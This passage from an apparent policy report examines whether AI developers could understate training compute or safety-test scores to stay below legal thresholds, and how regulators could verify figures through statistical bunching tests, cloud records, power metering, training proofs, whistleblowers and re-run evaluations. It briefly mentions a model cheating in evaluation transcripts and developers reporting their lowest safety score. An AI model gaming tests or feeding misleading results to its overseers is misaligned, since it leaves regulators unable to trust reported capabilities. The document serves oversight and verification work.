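If the distribution is continuous, θ is zero. If values are twice as dense just below the threshold as just above it, θ is −0.69. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the variance of the estimate, from which the standard error is

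SE = √((24 ÷ 5) × (1 ÷ f⁺ + 1 ÷ f⁻) ÷ (n × h))

where n is the number of values and h is the width of the band the analyst uses on each side. A wider band includes more values, but it also brings in values that say less about the threshold itself.

Both methods leave choices to the analyst, such as the width of the bins and the shape of the curve. Ghanem and Zhang repeated their test with three settings and found that the setting affected the results. An analyst could therefore try many settings and publish only the most striking result, which is the kind of behaviour the test is meant to detect.

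### Heaps that nobody intended

Rounding alone can create an excess. Under one common rule, which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses for fuel economy labels, a value exactly halfway between two whole numbers rounds to the even one. If instruments record values to one decimal place, the eleven values from 23.5 to 24.5 round to 24, but only the nine from 24.6 to 25.4 round to 25. If a legal limit lies between 24 and 25 and the values are evenly spread, 1,000 of these records will split about 550 to 450 even if nobody has changed a reading. An analyst who expected an even split would put the probability of such a result below 1 in 1,000.

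For compute, rounding has a larger effect at a power of ten. With two significant figures, 9.9 × 10^24 covers a range of 10^23 FLOP, while 1.0 × 10^25 covers a range of 5.5 × 10^23. Even if developers ignored the European threshold, 1.0 × 10^25 would appear about five times as often as 9.9 × 10^24. It would also be on the favourable side, because the threshold covers only values greater than 10^25.

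A change of scale can also cause a jump. China's air pollution index converts the concentrations of several pollutants into a single number. According to Ghanem and Zhang, one index point just above 100 covers a range of sulphur dioxide concentrations about three times as wide as one point just below 100. The distribution of index values would therefore jump at 100 even if every city reported honestly, so they tested the concentrations instead.

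European compute figures could have a similar break, because the Commission uses a broader definition of training compute for models with systemic risk than for other models. Suppose a model used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data. Under the narrower definition, its recorded value would be 8.4 × 10^24. A model that used 1.01 × 10^25 in total would be recorded at the full amount. A database that mixed the two definitions would have a gap just under the threshold, which could hide real bunching.

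Some biases don't cause bunching. Ghanem and Zhang point out that if a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and no jump would appear. Similarly, no jump would appear if a developer's logs always left out one category of computation. Finding no bunching near a threshold therefore doesn't show that the records are accurate.

### Air that was just clean enough

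In China, a "blue-sky day" was a day when a city's pollution index was 100 or lower. Cities reported their own readings, and the number of blue-sky days counted in the evaluation of local officials. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic monitors got full marks for air quality in an annual environmental ranking if more than 85 percent of its days were blue-sky days. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* describes another incentive, a national award that required at least 80 percent blue-sky days from 2003 and at least 85 percent from 2007.

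Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily pollutant concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They applied McCrary's test to coarse dust particles (PM10), which caused about three quarters of the days above the limit. In 61 cities (55 percent of the sample), significantly more readings fell just below the limit than just above it. At the 5 percent significance level they used, about six cities would be expected to show this pattern by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom pushed a city over the limit, showed no comparable pattern.

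Some cities also got more blue-sky days honestly, by temporarily closing factories or requiring cleaner fuel. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such measures could move many days below the limit but shouldn't create a sharp edge there, because cities can't control the wind. Even if officials aim slightly below the limit, the weather will scatter the actual readings on both sides of it, so a sharp edge suggests that somebody saw the reading before deciding what to record.

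That decision need not have involved inventing a number, because an official could discard the worst hours of PM10 readings and blame faulty equipment. A daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of valid measurements, compared with 18 for the two gases. In a second analysis, Ghanem and Zhang compared pairs of similar cities on days with similar visibility and weather. Anomalies were more likely on clear days with little wind, when a false reading would be harder to notice. They call their evidence only suggestive because it depends on the assumption that true concentrations do not jump at the limit.

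The test shows how confident an analyst can be that a jump exists, but it doesn't measure how much manipulation took place. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, estimated the amount for each city and year. For Beijing, the estimates ranged from 4 to 16.8 percent of reported blue-sky days. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* also found a significant discontinuity, using the published index for 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. The index is weaker evidence than the concentrations, although the conversion for PM10 has no break at 100.

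### Cars and chips built to fit the rule

A carmaker controls fuel economy much more precisely than a city controls its air. The largest excess Sallee and Slemrod found was at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the Gas Guzzler Tax ends and a car saves its buyer $1,000. Their curve predicted that 57 percent of the models within one mile per gallon of this cut-off would be above it, but 82 percent were. If every model that moved stayed within that range, carmakers moved about 58 percent of the models in it that would otherwise have been taxed. Sallee and Slemrod put the share at more than two thirds.

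A small commercial advantage was enough to cause bunching in American fuel economy ratings, where only the number on the label was at stake. The labels show whole numbers, so a car at 29.5 gets a label of 30 and a car at 29.4 gets 29. Of 1,424 highway ratings right beside such a cut-off, 791 were on the side that rounds up, where about 710 would have been expected.

The excess at .5 is hard to explain as an accident of engineering, because it did not appear among 5,422 car ratings above the taxed range or among 3,236 ratings for light trucks, which are exempt. Canada introduced taxes and rebates in March 2007 that surprised the industry, creating a natural experiment. Sallee and Slemrod looked at models that had been close to a cut-off and whose fuel economy changed the following year. Of these, 26 ended up at the cut-off or within 0.2 litres per 100 kilometres on its favourable side, and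 only 3 ended up within the same distance on the other side.

Most of these changes were probably real. Carmakers can fit lighter parts, reprogram the engine or add a spoiler late in development. They gain little by repeating a test until they get a lucky result, because US rules require them to report and average all valid tests. Other changes are harder to classify, such as a feature in some manual cars that forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. This improves the official rating, but drivers can buy kits marketed as disabling the feature. The rating is a true test result, but it may not reflect how people drive the car.

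Training compute is more like fuel economy than air pollution in this respect, because a developer chooses the size of its model and dataset and can stop a run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Ghanem and Zhang's argument that honest effort produces no sharp jump therefore doesn't apply. Recorded values would gather just below 10^25 FLOP whether developers trained less or recorded the lower of two estimates, so even a very sharp jump there would not distinguish the two.

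The closest documented case in AI concerns chips. The United States restricts exports of AI chips above certain speeds, which it measures as total processing performance (TPP). Under the official definition quoted in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, as is usual. At 16 bits, the A100's 312 trillion operations per second give a TPP of 4,992, and the H100's 989 trillion give 15,824.

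The rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) sets out the limits in the version of January 2025. Together, they left a chip uncontrolled in these cases:

| Total processing performance | Performance density needed to stay uncontrolled |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 |
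| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | None, always controlled |

A chip just under 2,400 needs more than about 750 square millimetres to satisfy the density limit. A chip just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres, which is larger than manufacturers can print as a single chip. The practical ceiling for a single chip was therefore 2,400, less than half the A100's figure and about 15 percent of the H100's.

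Nvidia designed three chips, the L2, L20 and H20, mainly for export, and they were the fastest it could sell abroad under these limits. This was a design change rather than misreporting, because a chip with a lower speed limit does less work per second and a buyer can measure that. The case shows that AI companies will build a product around a published number when enough revenue depends on it, but not whether they would also record a false one.

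### Picking the result that passes

Published research offers a closer parallel to a developer choosing between defensible estimates. Economists usually summarise a statistical test with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the effect under study doesn't exist. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, and journals prefer significant results. Researchers can often analyse the same data in several reasonable ways, each giving a different p-value.

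In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. Many p-values were above 0.25, relatively few were between 0.10 and 0.25, and there was a second peak just below 0.05. They estimate that 10 to 20 percent of the results just below 0.05 are tests that would otherwise have fallen between 0.10 and 0.25.

The valley is hard to explain by editors rejecting weak findings alone, though that could explain a shortage of high p-values. An editor has little reason to reject a paper with a p-value of 0.15 and accept one with 0.40. But a researcher who gets 0.15 is close enough to the threshold that a different set of control variables might bring the p-value below it. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that some researchers choose the specification that gives a significant result. Each published test could pass inspection on its own, as could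 the lower of two honest compute estimates.

The finding may not apply elsewhere. Brodeur and colleagues note that the three journals reject most submissions and that publication in them brings unusually large rewards, so researchers who submit to them may have stronger motives than those who publish in other journals or disciplines. Still, the finding shows that educated people with professional standards can produce bunching when they choose their own method and one side of a line brings greater rewards. Developers near a legal threshold are in a similar position, but how many of them respond in the same way would have to be measured.

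Developers have comparable choices over tasks, attempts and scoring in safety tests. Economics papers all use the same 0.05 significance convention, but each AI developer sets its own thresholds and often replaces its tests. An analyst would have to combine scores by their distance from very different thresholds, and would need the discarded runs to know what else the developer could have reported.

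### The models near 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP. The list runs to about mid-2025, before the European duties took effect. Nine of the models are within a factor of two above the threshold:

| Basis of the compute figure | Models between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| The developer stated it | Inflection-2 |
| Epoch AI calculated it from the model's parameters and training data | Aramco's Metabrain, GLM-4, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra |
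| The developer compared the model with GPT-4 | Inflection-2.5 |
| Epoch AI estimated it from the cost of training | Mistral Large |
| Epoch AI estimated it from test scores | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Only one of the nine figures is a total that the developer published. Inflection stated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which equals the European threshold without exceeding it.

Epoch AI's notes also mention four models somewhat below 10^25: Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24, Llama-3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24, and Yi Lightning and Meta's video model Movie Gen, both just under the threshold. Epoch AI describes Movie Gen's figure as reported, and also cites a reported figure for the image model Stable Diffusion 3 that is below 10^23, the European threshold for general-purpose models. These are isolated examples, not a full count of developers who state a figure below a threshold.

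The split of nine models above the 10^25 threshold and four below is weak evidence that developers don't avoid it, because Epoch AI was searching for models above it. Epoch AI also knows of 22 more models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out being above. The split becomes seven to six if the two Inflection models, both recorded as 1.0 × 10^25, count as not exceeding the threshold.

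Inflection-2.5 shows how easily an outside estimate can move relative to the threshold. Inflection said the model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, because Inflection-2.5 did better on tests than Inflection-2 and had probably used at least as much compute. This judgement is reasonable, but it moved the model from clearly below the threshold to exactly on it.

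The list has five models within a factor of two of the American threshold of 10^26. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-4.5 are below it, and Claude Opus 4 is above. This split is weak evidence that values gather below the threshold, because if each side were equally likely, at least four of the five would fall below it 19 percent of the time. The developers published none of the five totals. The entry for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, conflicts with Epoch AI's evidence about the data centre in Arizona, which implies at least 1.2 × 10^26 at 40 percent utilisation.

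Compute estimates based on test scores are particularly unsuitable for finding bunching. When Epoch AI applied its method to models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is wider than the window around the threshold. It estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 and Llama-3 70B at 2.0 × 10^25, although both models were below 10^25. Errors this large would hide a cluster at 9.9 × 10^24 by spreading it across both sides of the threshold.

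Outside estimates alone also cannot show a reporting bias, because they approximate a model's true compute and the bias exists only in the figure the developer records. They become useful when compared with developers' figures for the same models. If developers' figures clustered below the threshold and accurate independent estimates did not, the likely cause would be how developers calculated or chose their figures. If both clustered there, developers would probably be training smaller models.

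### How many models would a test need?

If 20 models were within a factor of two of a threshold and the rest of the distribution predicted an even split, at least 15 would have to fall below the threshold before chance became an unlikely explanation. Chance alone would put 15 or more below it 2 percent of the time, and 14 or more 6 percent of the time. The excess that Sallee and Slemrod found among 249 cars was a 60 to 40 split. Among 20 models, that would be 12 to 8, and chance alone would put 12 or more below the threshold about a quarter of the time.

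The table shows what such a test could detect if some models that belong just above the threshold have recorded values just below it. The last column assumes a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

| Share of models just above the line that move below it | Expected share below | Chance that 20 models reveal it | Models needed near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
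| One in ten | 55% | 6% | About 620 |
| One in four | 62.5% | 18% | About 100 |
| One in two | 75% | 62% | About 25 |

With 20 models, an analyst would therefore usually miss the effect even if a quarter of the developers just above the threshold had managed to get below it. An even split may also be the wrong baseline. If smaller models are more common, so that the curve predicts 60 percent below the threshold, 17 of the 20 must fall there to be significant at the same 5 percent level. McCrary's test needs even more data because it estimates the density right at the threshold. With ten models in the band on each side, its standard error is nearly 1, so values would have to be about five times as dense below the threshold as above it for the result to be significant. The formula is also unreliable for samples this small.

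The number of large models is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Most of these models will be too far above the threshold to be useful in a test. On Epoch AI's list, 9 of the 33 models were within a factor of two of 10^25. If that share holds, 28 to 83 of the forecast models will be just above the threshold in 2028. If as many again are just below it, a test would have 56 to 167 models. That would be enough to detect a large response, in which half the developers move, and numbers towards the upper end would also reveal a response by one in four. At 10^26, the same calculation gives about 25 to 80 models, which would be enough to detect only the large response. The share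 near 10^25 may well fall as developers train bigger models, which would delay a useful test.

These calculations assume that the analyst has an accurate figure for every model. If developers publish a total for only one model in nine, as on the list of models just above 10^25, the analyst would have 6 to 19 figures for the test in 2028. The lack of disclosure is therefore a greater obstacle than the number of models.

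An analyst could make better use of the existing figures. DataHub, a data-sharing site, published a copy of Epoch AI's database in March 2026 with separate fields for the estimation method, the upper and lower bounds, and the confidence in each entry, so an analyst could leave out the speculative estimates. Following the car study, an analyst could also combine models from several thresholds, compare releases before and after August 2025, and check that values do not gather in the same way at a figure with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25. The European line at 10^23 should have many more models near it, because small training runs are cheaper, but the duties there are lighter, so developers have less reason to avoid them.

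The car study also shows why a regulator's own files may not reveal a heap. The US tax authority lists only the cars that pay the Gas Guzzler Tax, so the largest heap, just past the 22.5 cut-off, doesn't appear in its data. Sallee and Slemrod found it because the Environmental Protection Agency also publishes test results for untaxed cars. The European Commission ordinarily receives no figures below 10^25, so even 300 notifications wouldn't reveal a heap just under the threshold.

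## How can outsiders check a reported figure?

A statistical test needs many figures. A regulator who doubts a single figure can look for other evidence about the model, but so far has few tools for doing this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed techniques for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check them. Test scores are easier to check, because an outsider can repeat many tests for thousands of dollars but can't repeat a training run that cost millions.

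### How accurate a compute check must be

Suppose an official independently estimates a model's training compute to determine whether it was 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The natural dividing line is 10^25, about 10 percent away from either value. If the errors are normally distributed and the official is willing to be wrong 5 percent of the time in each case, the estimate needs a standard deviation of about 6 percent or less. A twofold understatement, such as a model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP recorded as 0.9 × 10^25, can be detected with a standard deviation of up to about 21 percent.

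### Comparing a developer's own estimates

The simplest check is to ask the developer for both standard estimates, one based on the model's design and one based on its chips, and compare them. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They allow such a wide gap because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, mainly when someone has to guess an input. Under the tenfold rule, a regulator would accept a design-based estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP alongside a chip-based one of 8 × 10^25. A twofold limit would be stricter, but it would still miss a developer that slightly understates its compute to stay below the threshold.

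This check is best at catching mistakes. For example, if a developer copied the chip's "sparse" speed from the datasheet, its chip-based estimate would be double the design-based one. An official could trace the discrepancy by asking for the inputs. The check is poor at catching fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer supplies both estimates and could make two false ones agree.

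An official can make a third estimate from energy use. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption and training time and to supply both on request. Dividing the energy by a chip's average power gives an approximate number of chip-hours, which the official can compare with the number in the developer's calculation. The developer also supplies the energy figure, but it has to be consistent with electricity bills and environmental reports that other people may have seen.

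### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors use allocation logs, billing records and usage data to add up the FLOP available to each customer. They designed these audits to enforce possible limits on foreign customers' computing power, and believe the audits could be introduced within about a year. They rate the audits as medium in effectiveness and fairly high in intrusiveness.

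Billing records show how many chips were used and for how long, but not their utilisation. The example model's 8,192 chips could have performed at most 1.98 × 10^25 operations in 28.3 days. A total of 0.9 × 10^25 would mean a utilisation of 45 percent, and 1.1 × 10^25 a utilisation of 56 percent. Both are within the typical range of 20 to 60 percent, so the records are consistent with either total. A developer that achieved 60 percent could claim 20 percent and understate its compute threefold without contradicting its bills.

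Data on activity inside the cluster, such as traffic between chips, would narrow the range, although Erben and colleagues note that even these data give only an upper bound on the size of a training run. A customer may use the same chips for failed experiments, for other models or to answer users' questions. An auditor who could run the developer's training program on the same cluster for an hour could measure how many tokens it processes per second. Multiplying this rate by the training time in the cloud company's records would give an independent estimate of the number of training tokens. If the setup stayed the same throughout the run, this would be much more precise than an estimate based on guessed utilisation, but the developer would have to let the auditor use its software.

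Automatic classifiers can help separate training from other work. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, a classifier would produce many false alarms if large training runs are rare. If 1 job in 100 is a large training run and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds of job, only about 16 percent of the jobs it flags would be large training runs.

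A cloud company's records of a developer's computing are incomplete if the developer also uses other cloud companies or owns chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the records less independent. Jurisdiction is another obstacle for the European Commission, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof of compliance. A developer with an accurate figure would lose little by doing this, apart from some confidentiality.

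An official has to know that a training run took place before requesting records of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, and 2,500 do so in about four months. A run above the European threshold of 10^25 could therefore take place in a facility too small for satellites to detect reliably. A run above the American threshold of 10^26 would take 10,000 chips almost ten months, so it is more likely to need a larger, more visible facility.

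### Performance too good for the reported compute

A model that scores far above others with the same reported compute is worth investigating further. This check requires only the model's test scores and the compute of comparable models, not confidential information about training, so Erben and colleagues suggest using it for spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold.

Estimates of training compute based on evaluation scores are inaccurate. Epoch AI's were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, about one honest developer in 20 would appear to have used more than five times its reported compute. An official who flagged only gaps larger than fivefold would catch 95 percent of false reports only if they understated compute by a factor of about 25 or more.

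An outlier may also have an honest explanation, such as better algorithms or distillation from a larger model. The Commission lets providers leave out the larger model's training compute. The check can give an official a reason to ask for records, but it can't show that the reported figure is wrong.

### Power draw

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter provides evidence about compute without revealing the developer's program or data. In the simplest form of the method, the verifier subtracts the energy the machine would have used anyway and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

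C ≈ (E − E₀) ÷ r

Here E is the measured energy, E₀ is the overhead, and r is the average energy per operation, which the verifier finds by running known workloads on the same kind of chip.

A 2026 experiment tested this approach on two linked V100s, which are older Nvidia chips. The researcher trained small language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, varying settings such as the number of layers and the length of the text, and ran each configuration ten times. The estimator used readings of power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, but had no access to the program. The researcher calibrated it on two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

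A simple formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1 percent on the held-out runs. Dropping two of the signals and using only power reduced the error to 12.9 percent. A small neural network, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways, had an error of 10.4 percent, just above the researcher's goal of less than 10 percent. The error rose when the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator.

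A median error of 10.4 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percent if the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero. An official using an estimator with that error would confuse 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP about one time in four, but would misjudge a twofold difference only about one time in 80. These figures apply to workloads not designed to fool the estimator, run on two chips and measured by the chips' own sensors. A real training run uses thousands of newer chips, and nobody knows yet whether the errors would grow or partly cancel out at that scale.

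Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and concluded that power draw alone gives only a wide range for total compute, though additional information narrows it. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection at the scale of a whole facility. But it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

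Physical measurements also count operations that the rules may exclude, such as recalculated intermediate results. If the example model's developer left these out, an accurate meter would make its honest report look a quarter too low. To correct for this, the verifier would need to know how much the software recalculated, but power monitoring is supposed to work without such information about the program.

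Nvidia's H100 chip already has built-in counters that record floating-point operations, but they were designed for debugging and offer little protection against an owner who wants to change the result. According to estimates Ansari cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

### Proving what happened in a training run

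A developer could instead keep evidence that lets others check the training itself. In one approach, called proof of learning, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved starting point, and checks that it leads to the saved end point. At each save, the developer also gives the inspector a hash, which is a short code calculated from the saved parameters. If anyone alters the parameters later, they will no longer match the hash.

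Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system of this kind for fine-tuning and for generating answers. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It checks a block by repeating it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Only the block being checked has to fit into the protected memory. The customer learns whether the result matches but never sees the model's parameters. In tests on several openly available models, the system slowed fine-tuning only slightly.

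If a share f of the blocks is false, m random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

It takes 14 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false block if a fifth of the blocks are false, and 59 if a twentieth are.

A working proof of this kind could catch much smaller misstatements than a power meter could. Each block starts from the state where the previous one ended, so the inspector can compare the hashes to see whether any training is missing. The inspector can then calculate the compute almost exactly from the number of steps and the size of the model. A developer who reported 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as 0.9 × 10^25 would have to leave out 18 percent of the work, and the remaining record would no longer connect the initial parameters to the finished model.

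However, the proof covers only computation that changed the model's parameters. Even a perfect record of the example model's training run would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data, which takes the model's total over the European threshold. The developer would need separate evidence of that computation, including what it used to generate text it later discarded.

These methods are also not ready for the largest models. Jin and colleagues start from an existing model and do not cover pre-training. Ansari rates cryptographic proof of training as needing more research, partly because nobody has yet developed an efficient protocol that is provably secure. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents, give stronger guarantees but require much more computation. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 extra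 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters, whereas the example model processed 22 trillion tokens in training.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are the only check on this list that could expose an understatement of any size, including one made to stay just below a threshold. An employee may know that a company calculated two totals and recorded the lower one. Power meters and billing records can't show this, because both totals may be defensible and the evidence is in a message or a meeting.

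Outsiders can't schedule whistleblower reports. Few people at a company may know how it calculated the total, and an engineer who sees one part of the calculation may not realise that another part is missing. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels and protection from retaliation for employees of both developers and cloud companies. They leave open whether developers' reporting duties require more than the EU's general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act already applies to breaches of its rules. Koopmanschap and Barten found that, of eight proposals for international AI agreements, five include whistleblower protection, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work.

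### What present methods could catch

The table gives the smallest understatement each check could reliably catch. For performance and power, "reliably" means that the check wrongly flags at most 5 percent of honest reports and misses at most 5 percent of false ones. The other entries follow from the ranges and reasoning above.

| Check | What the verifier needs | Smallest understatement caught | Readiness |
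|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's two estimates | Both calculations and their inputs | More than twofold, if the inputs are honest | Usable now |
| Cloud records | Chip numbers and hours from every cloud company used | More than threefold, unless someone measures utilisation | Usable now at single companies |
| Performance | Test scores and the compute of similar models | About 25-fold | Usable now as a reason for questions |
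| Power draw | Meter readings and calibration on the same chips | About 1.7-fold, for honest workloads | Small experiments |
| Replayed training record | Saved states, data and suitable hardware | A few percent in principle, but only for the training run itself | Research |
| Whistleblower | Someone who knows and speaks | Any size | Depends on chance |

Present methods can detect a twofold understatement if the developer cooperates and the verifier can combine several methods, but they can't distinguish 0.9 from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Averaging estimates would help if their errors were independent, though it would take seven estimates, each with a standard deviation of 15 percent, to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 6 percent. Estimates of the same run share inputs, so their errors are not independent. Even an exact count of operations can't establish whether a discarded batch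 of text was a failed experiment.

### Repeating an evaluation

An outsider can check a test score by running the test again. To check a safety result, the outsider needs the same version of the model, usually with its safeguards switched off, and the same tasks, test software and settings the developer used. If any of these differ, a different score doesn't show that the developer misreported its own. For example, an evaluator who had only the Standard harness result for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 might have accused OpenAI of overstating the score by 37 points.

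OpenAI's o3 model is an older example of such a gap. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath when given a large computing budget. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Epoch had no access to OpenAI's internal test setup, so it could only suggest that OpenAI might have used better test software, more computation or a different selection of problems. The released version also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The two scores were therefore compatible with an honest report, although a customer who expected 25 percent from the released model would have been disappointed.

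Evaluators may depend on the developer for context as well as access. METR could examine what GPT-5.6 Sol did in each task, but it relied partly on OpenAI's scores to compare Sol with other models and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Someone who saw Irregular's tests of Astra but not OpenAI's own experiments would have been less worried about the model's hacking ability.

Chance also limits what an evaluator can learn by repeating a test. In the earlier example of a developer that runs a 50-task test five times, two runs can easily differ by 16 points on the same tasks. Suppose the developer reported only its lowest score, 43 percent, for a model that averages 50. An evaluator who ran the test ten more times would measure the average to within about 4 points. But a single run falls within 12 points of that average 95 percent of the time, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the developer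 had chosen its lowest score or had run the test only once. The evaluator could tell from a list of all the developer's runs.

Agreement between two low scores can also mislead. If the developer and the evaluator both use generic software and a small budget, both will underestimate a dangerous ability. An evaluator checking a score just below a safety threshold should therefore first reproduce the developer's result to confirm that the report is accurate, then try to get a higher score.

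### Reading transcripts and checking grades

A transcript records what a model did during a test, including its commands, its answers and any error messages. With the transcripts, an outsider can often check a score without running the model. In the earlier example of a hacking test, an outsider could use them to find the cheating, refusals and crashes behind the score of 46 percent and recalculate the score under any scoring rule.

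Reading only a sample of transcripts is risky when the test is small. If 3 of the 50 transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of ten misses all three about half the time. An evaluator can read all 50, but needs software to search thousands. Hamin and Edelman used software for such a search at the US government's testing centre. This kind of search may miss types of cheating that nobody thought to look for.

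The effort is worthwhile because a few transcripts can change the result greatly. METR could calculate its three very different estimates for Sol only because it knew which attempts involved cheating. An outsider given only the final number of successes could not have discovered the problem.

Checking the grades also requires the answers and the grading instructions. The evaluator can have a second person or program grade a sample without seeing the first grades, then compare the two sets. Where they disagree, the evaluator should check whether the errors mostly raise or mostly lower the score. A grader that wrongly fails 4 of 50 tasks and wrongly passes none lowers the score by 8 percentage points, which would take a model from 54 percent to 46 percent, below a 50 percent threshold.

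### Tasks the developer hasn't seen

If a developer knows the tasks in advance, its model may have learned the answers in training, or its engineers may have adjusted the test software until those particular tasks worked. Independent evaluators therefore keep some tasks secret. A model that does much better on the published tasks than on secret ones of equal difficulty has probably benefited from the developer's advance knowledge of the tasks.

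It's hard to know whether two test sets are equally difficult. OpenAI reported 13.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official settings, while ARC Prize reported 7.8 percent for Sol in its Standard harness. If the two figures come from different games, the gap may exist only because the public ones are easier. Chance alone can also produce a large gap when tests are small, almost 20 points with 50 public and 50 secret tasks and scores near 50 percent.

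Secret tasks can also leak during testing, because when an evaluator runs a model on the developer's servers, the developer could keep the tasks. The evaluator can ask for an agreement not to store them, run the model in a separate facility, or replace the tasks after use. Other researchers can't check secret tasks for mistakes, but an evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing old tasks once it has replaced them.

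### Is the tested model the one people use?

A correct score for one model is weak evidence about another model with the same name. Erben and colleagues list this as a weakness of thresholds based on test scores, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether the developer deployed the tested version. Hashing can partly solve this problem. The developer gives the evaluator a hash of the tested model's parameters, and anyone with access to the deployed parameters can later hash them and compare the two hashes.

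Most users can't see a commercial model's parameters, but the system built by Jin and colleagues could let them check those parameters indirectly. The provider commits to a hash of the model and records intermediate results when it answers a request. A customer can then have parts of that calculation repeated inside a protected area of a processor, using parameters that match the hash. If the provider had switched to a smaller model, the repeated results would differ from the recorded ones.

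Repeated calculations often differ slightly because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Evaluators have therefore accepted approximate matches, which can miss small changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact matches are usually possible if the provider records its chip type, software versions, number format and a few other settings. Only the number of requests the chips process together changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra number each time the model runs.

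Under fixed conditions, different chips of the same type gave identical results down to the last bit. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so a verifier may not need the same hardware. Most of these tests covered individual parts of a model with about 4 billion parameters, though one covered the whole model. Some software for models stored as short integers gave different results from one run to the next, so exact matching doesn't yet work for every setup.

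Even an exact match shows only that the provider used the declared parameters and calculation. The same parameters, with the same hash, can perform very differently in different test software, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. So an evaluator also needs a record of the test software and settings to know whether a score applies to the deployed product.

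## Which record, audit and penalty rules could prevent the bias?

An outsider can check a figure only if the developer has kept the calculation and somebody has a reason to ask for it. European law partly ensures both. The three American state laws do little to ensure either when a developer records a total just under the threshold. Economists have tested stronger rules on pollution auditors in India who had been reporting readings just below the legal limit.

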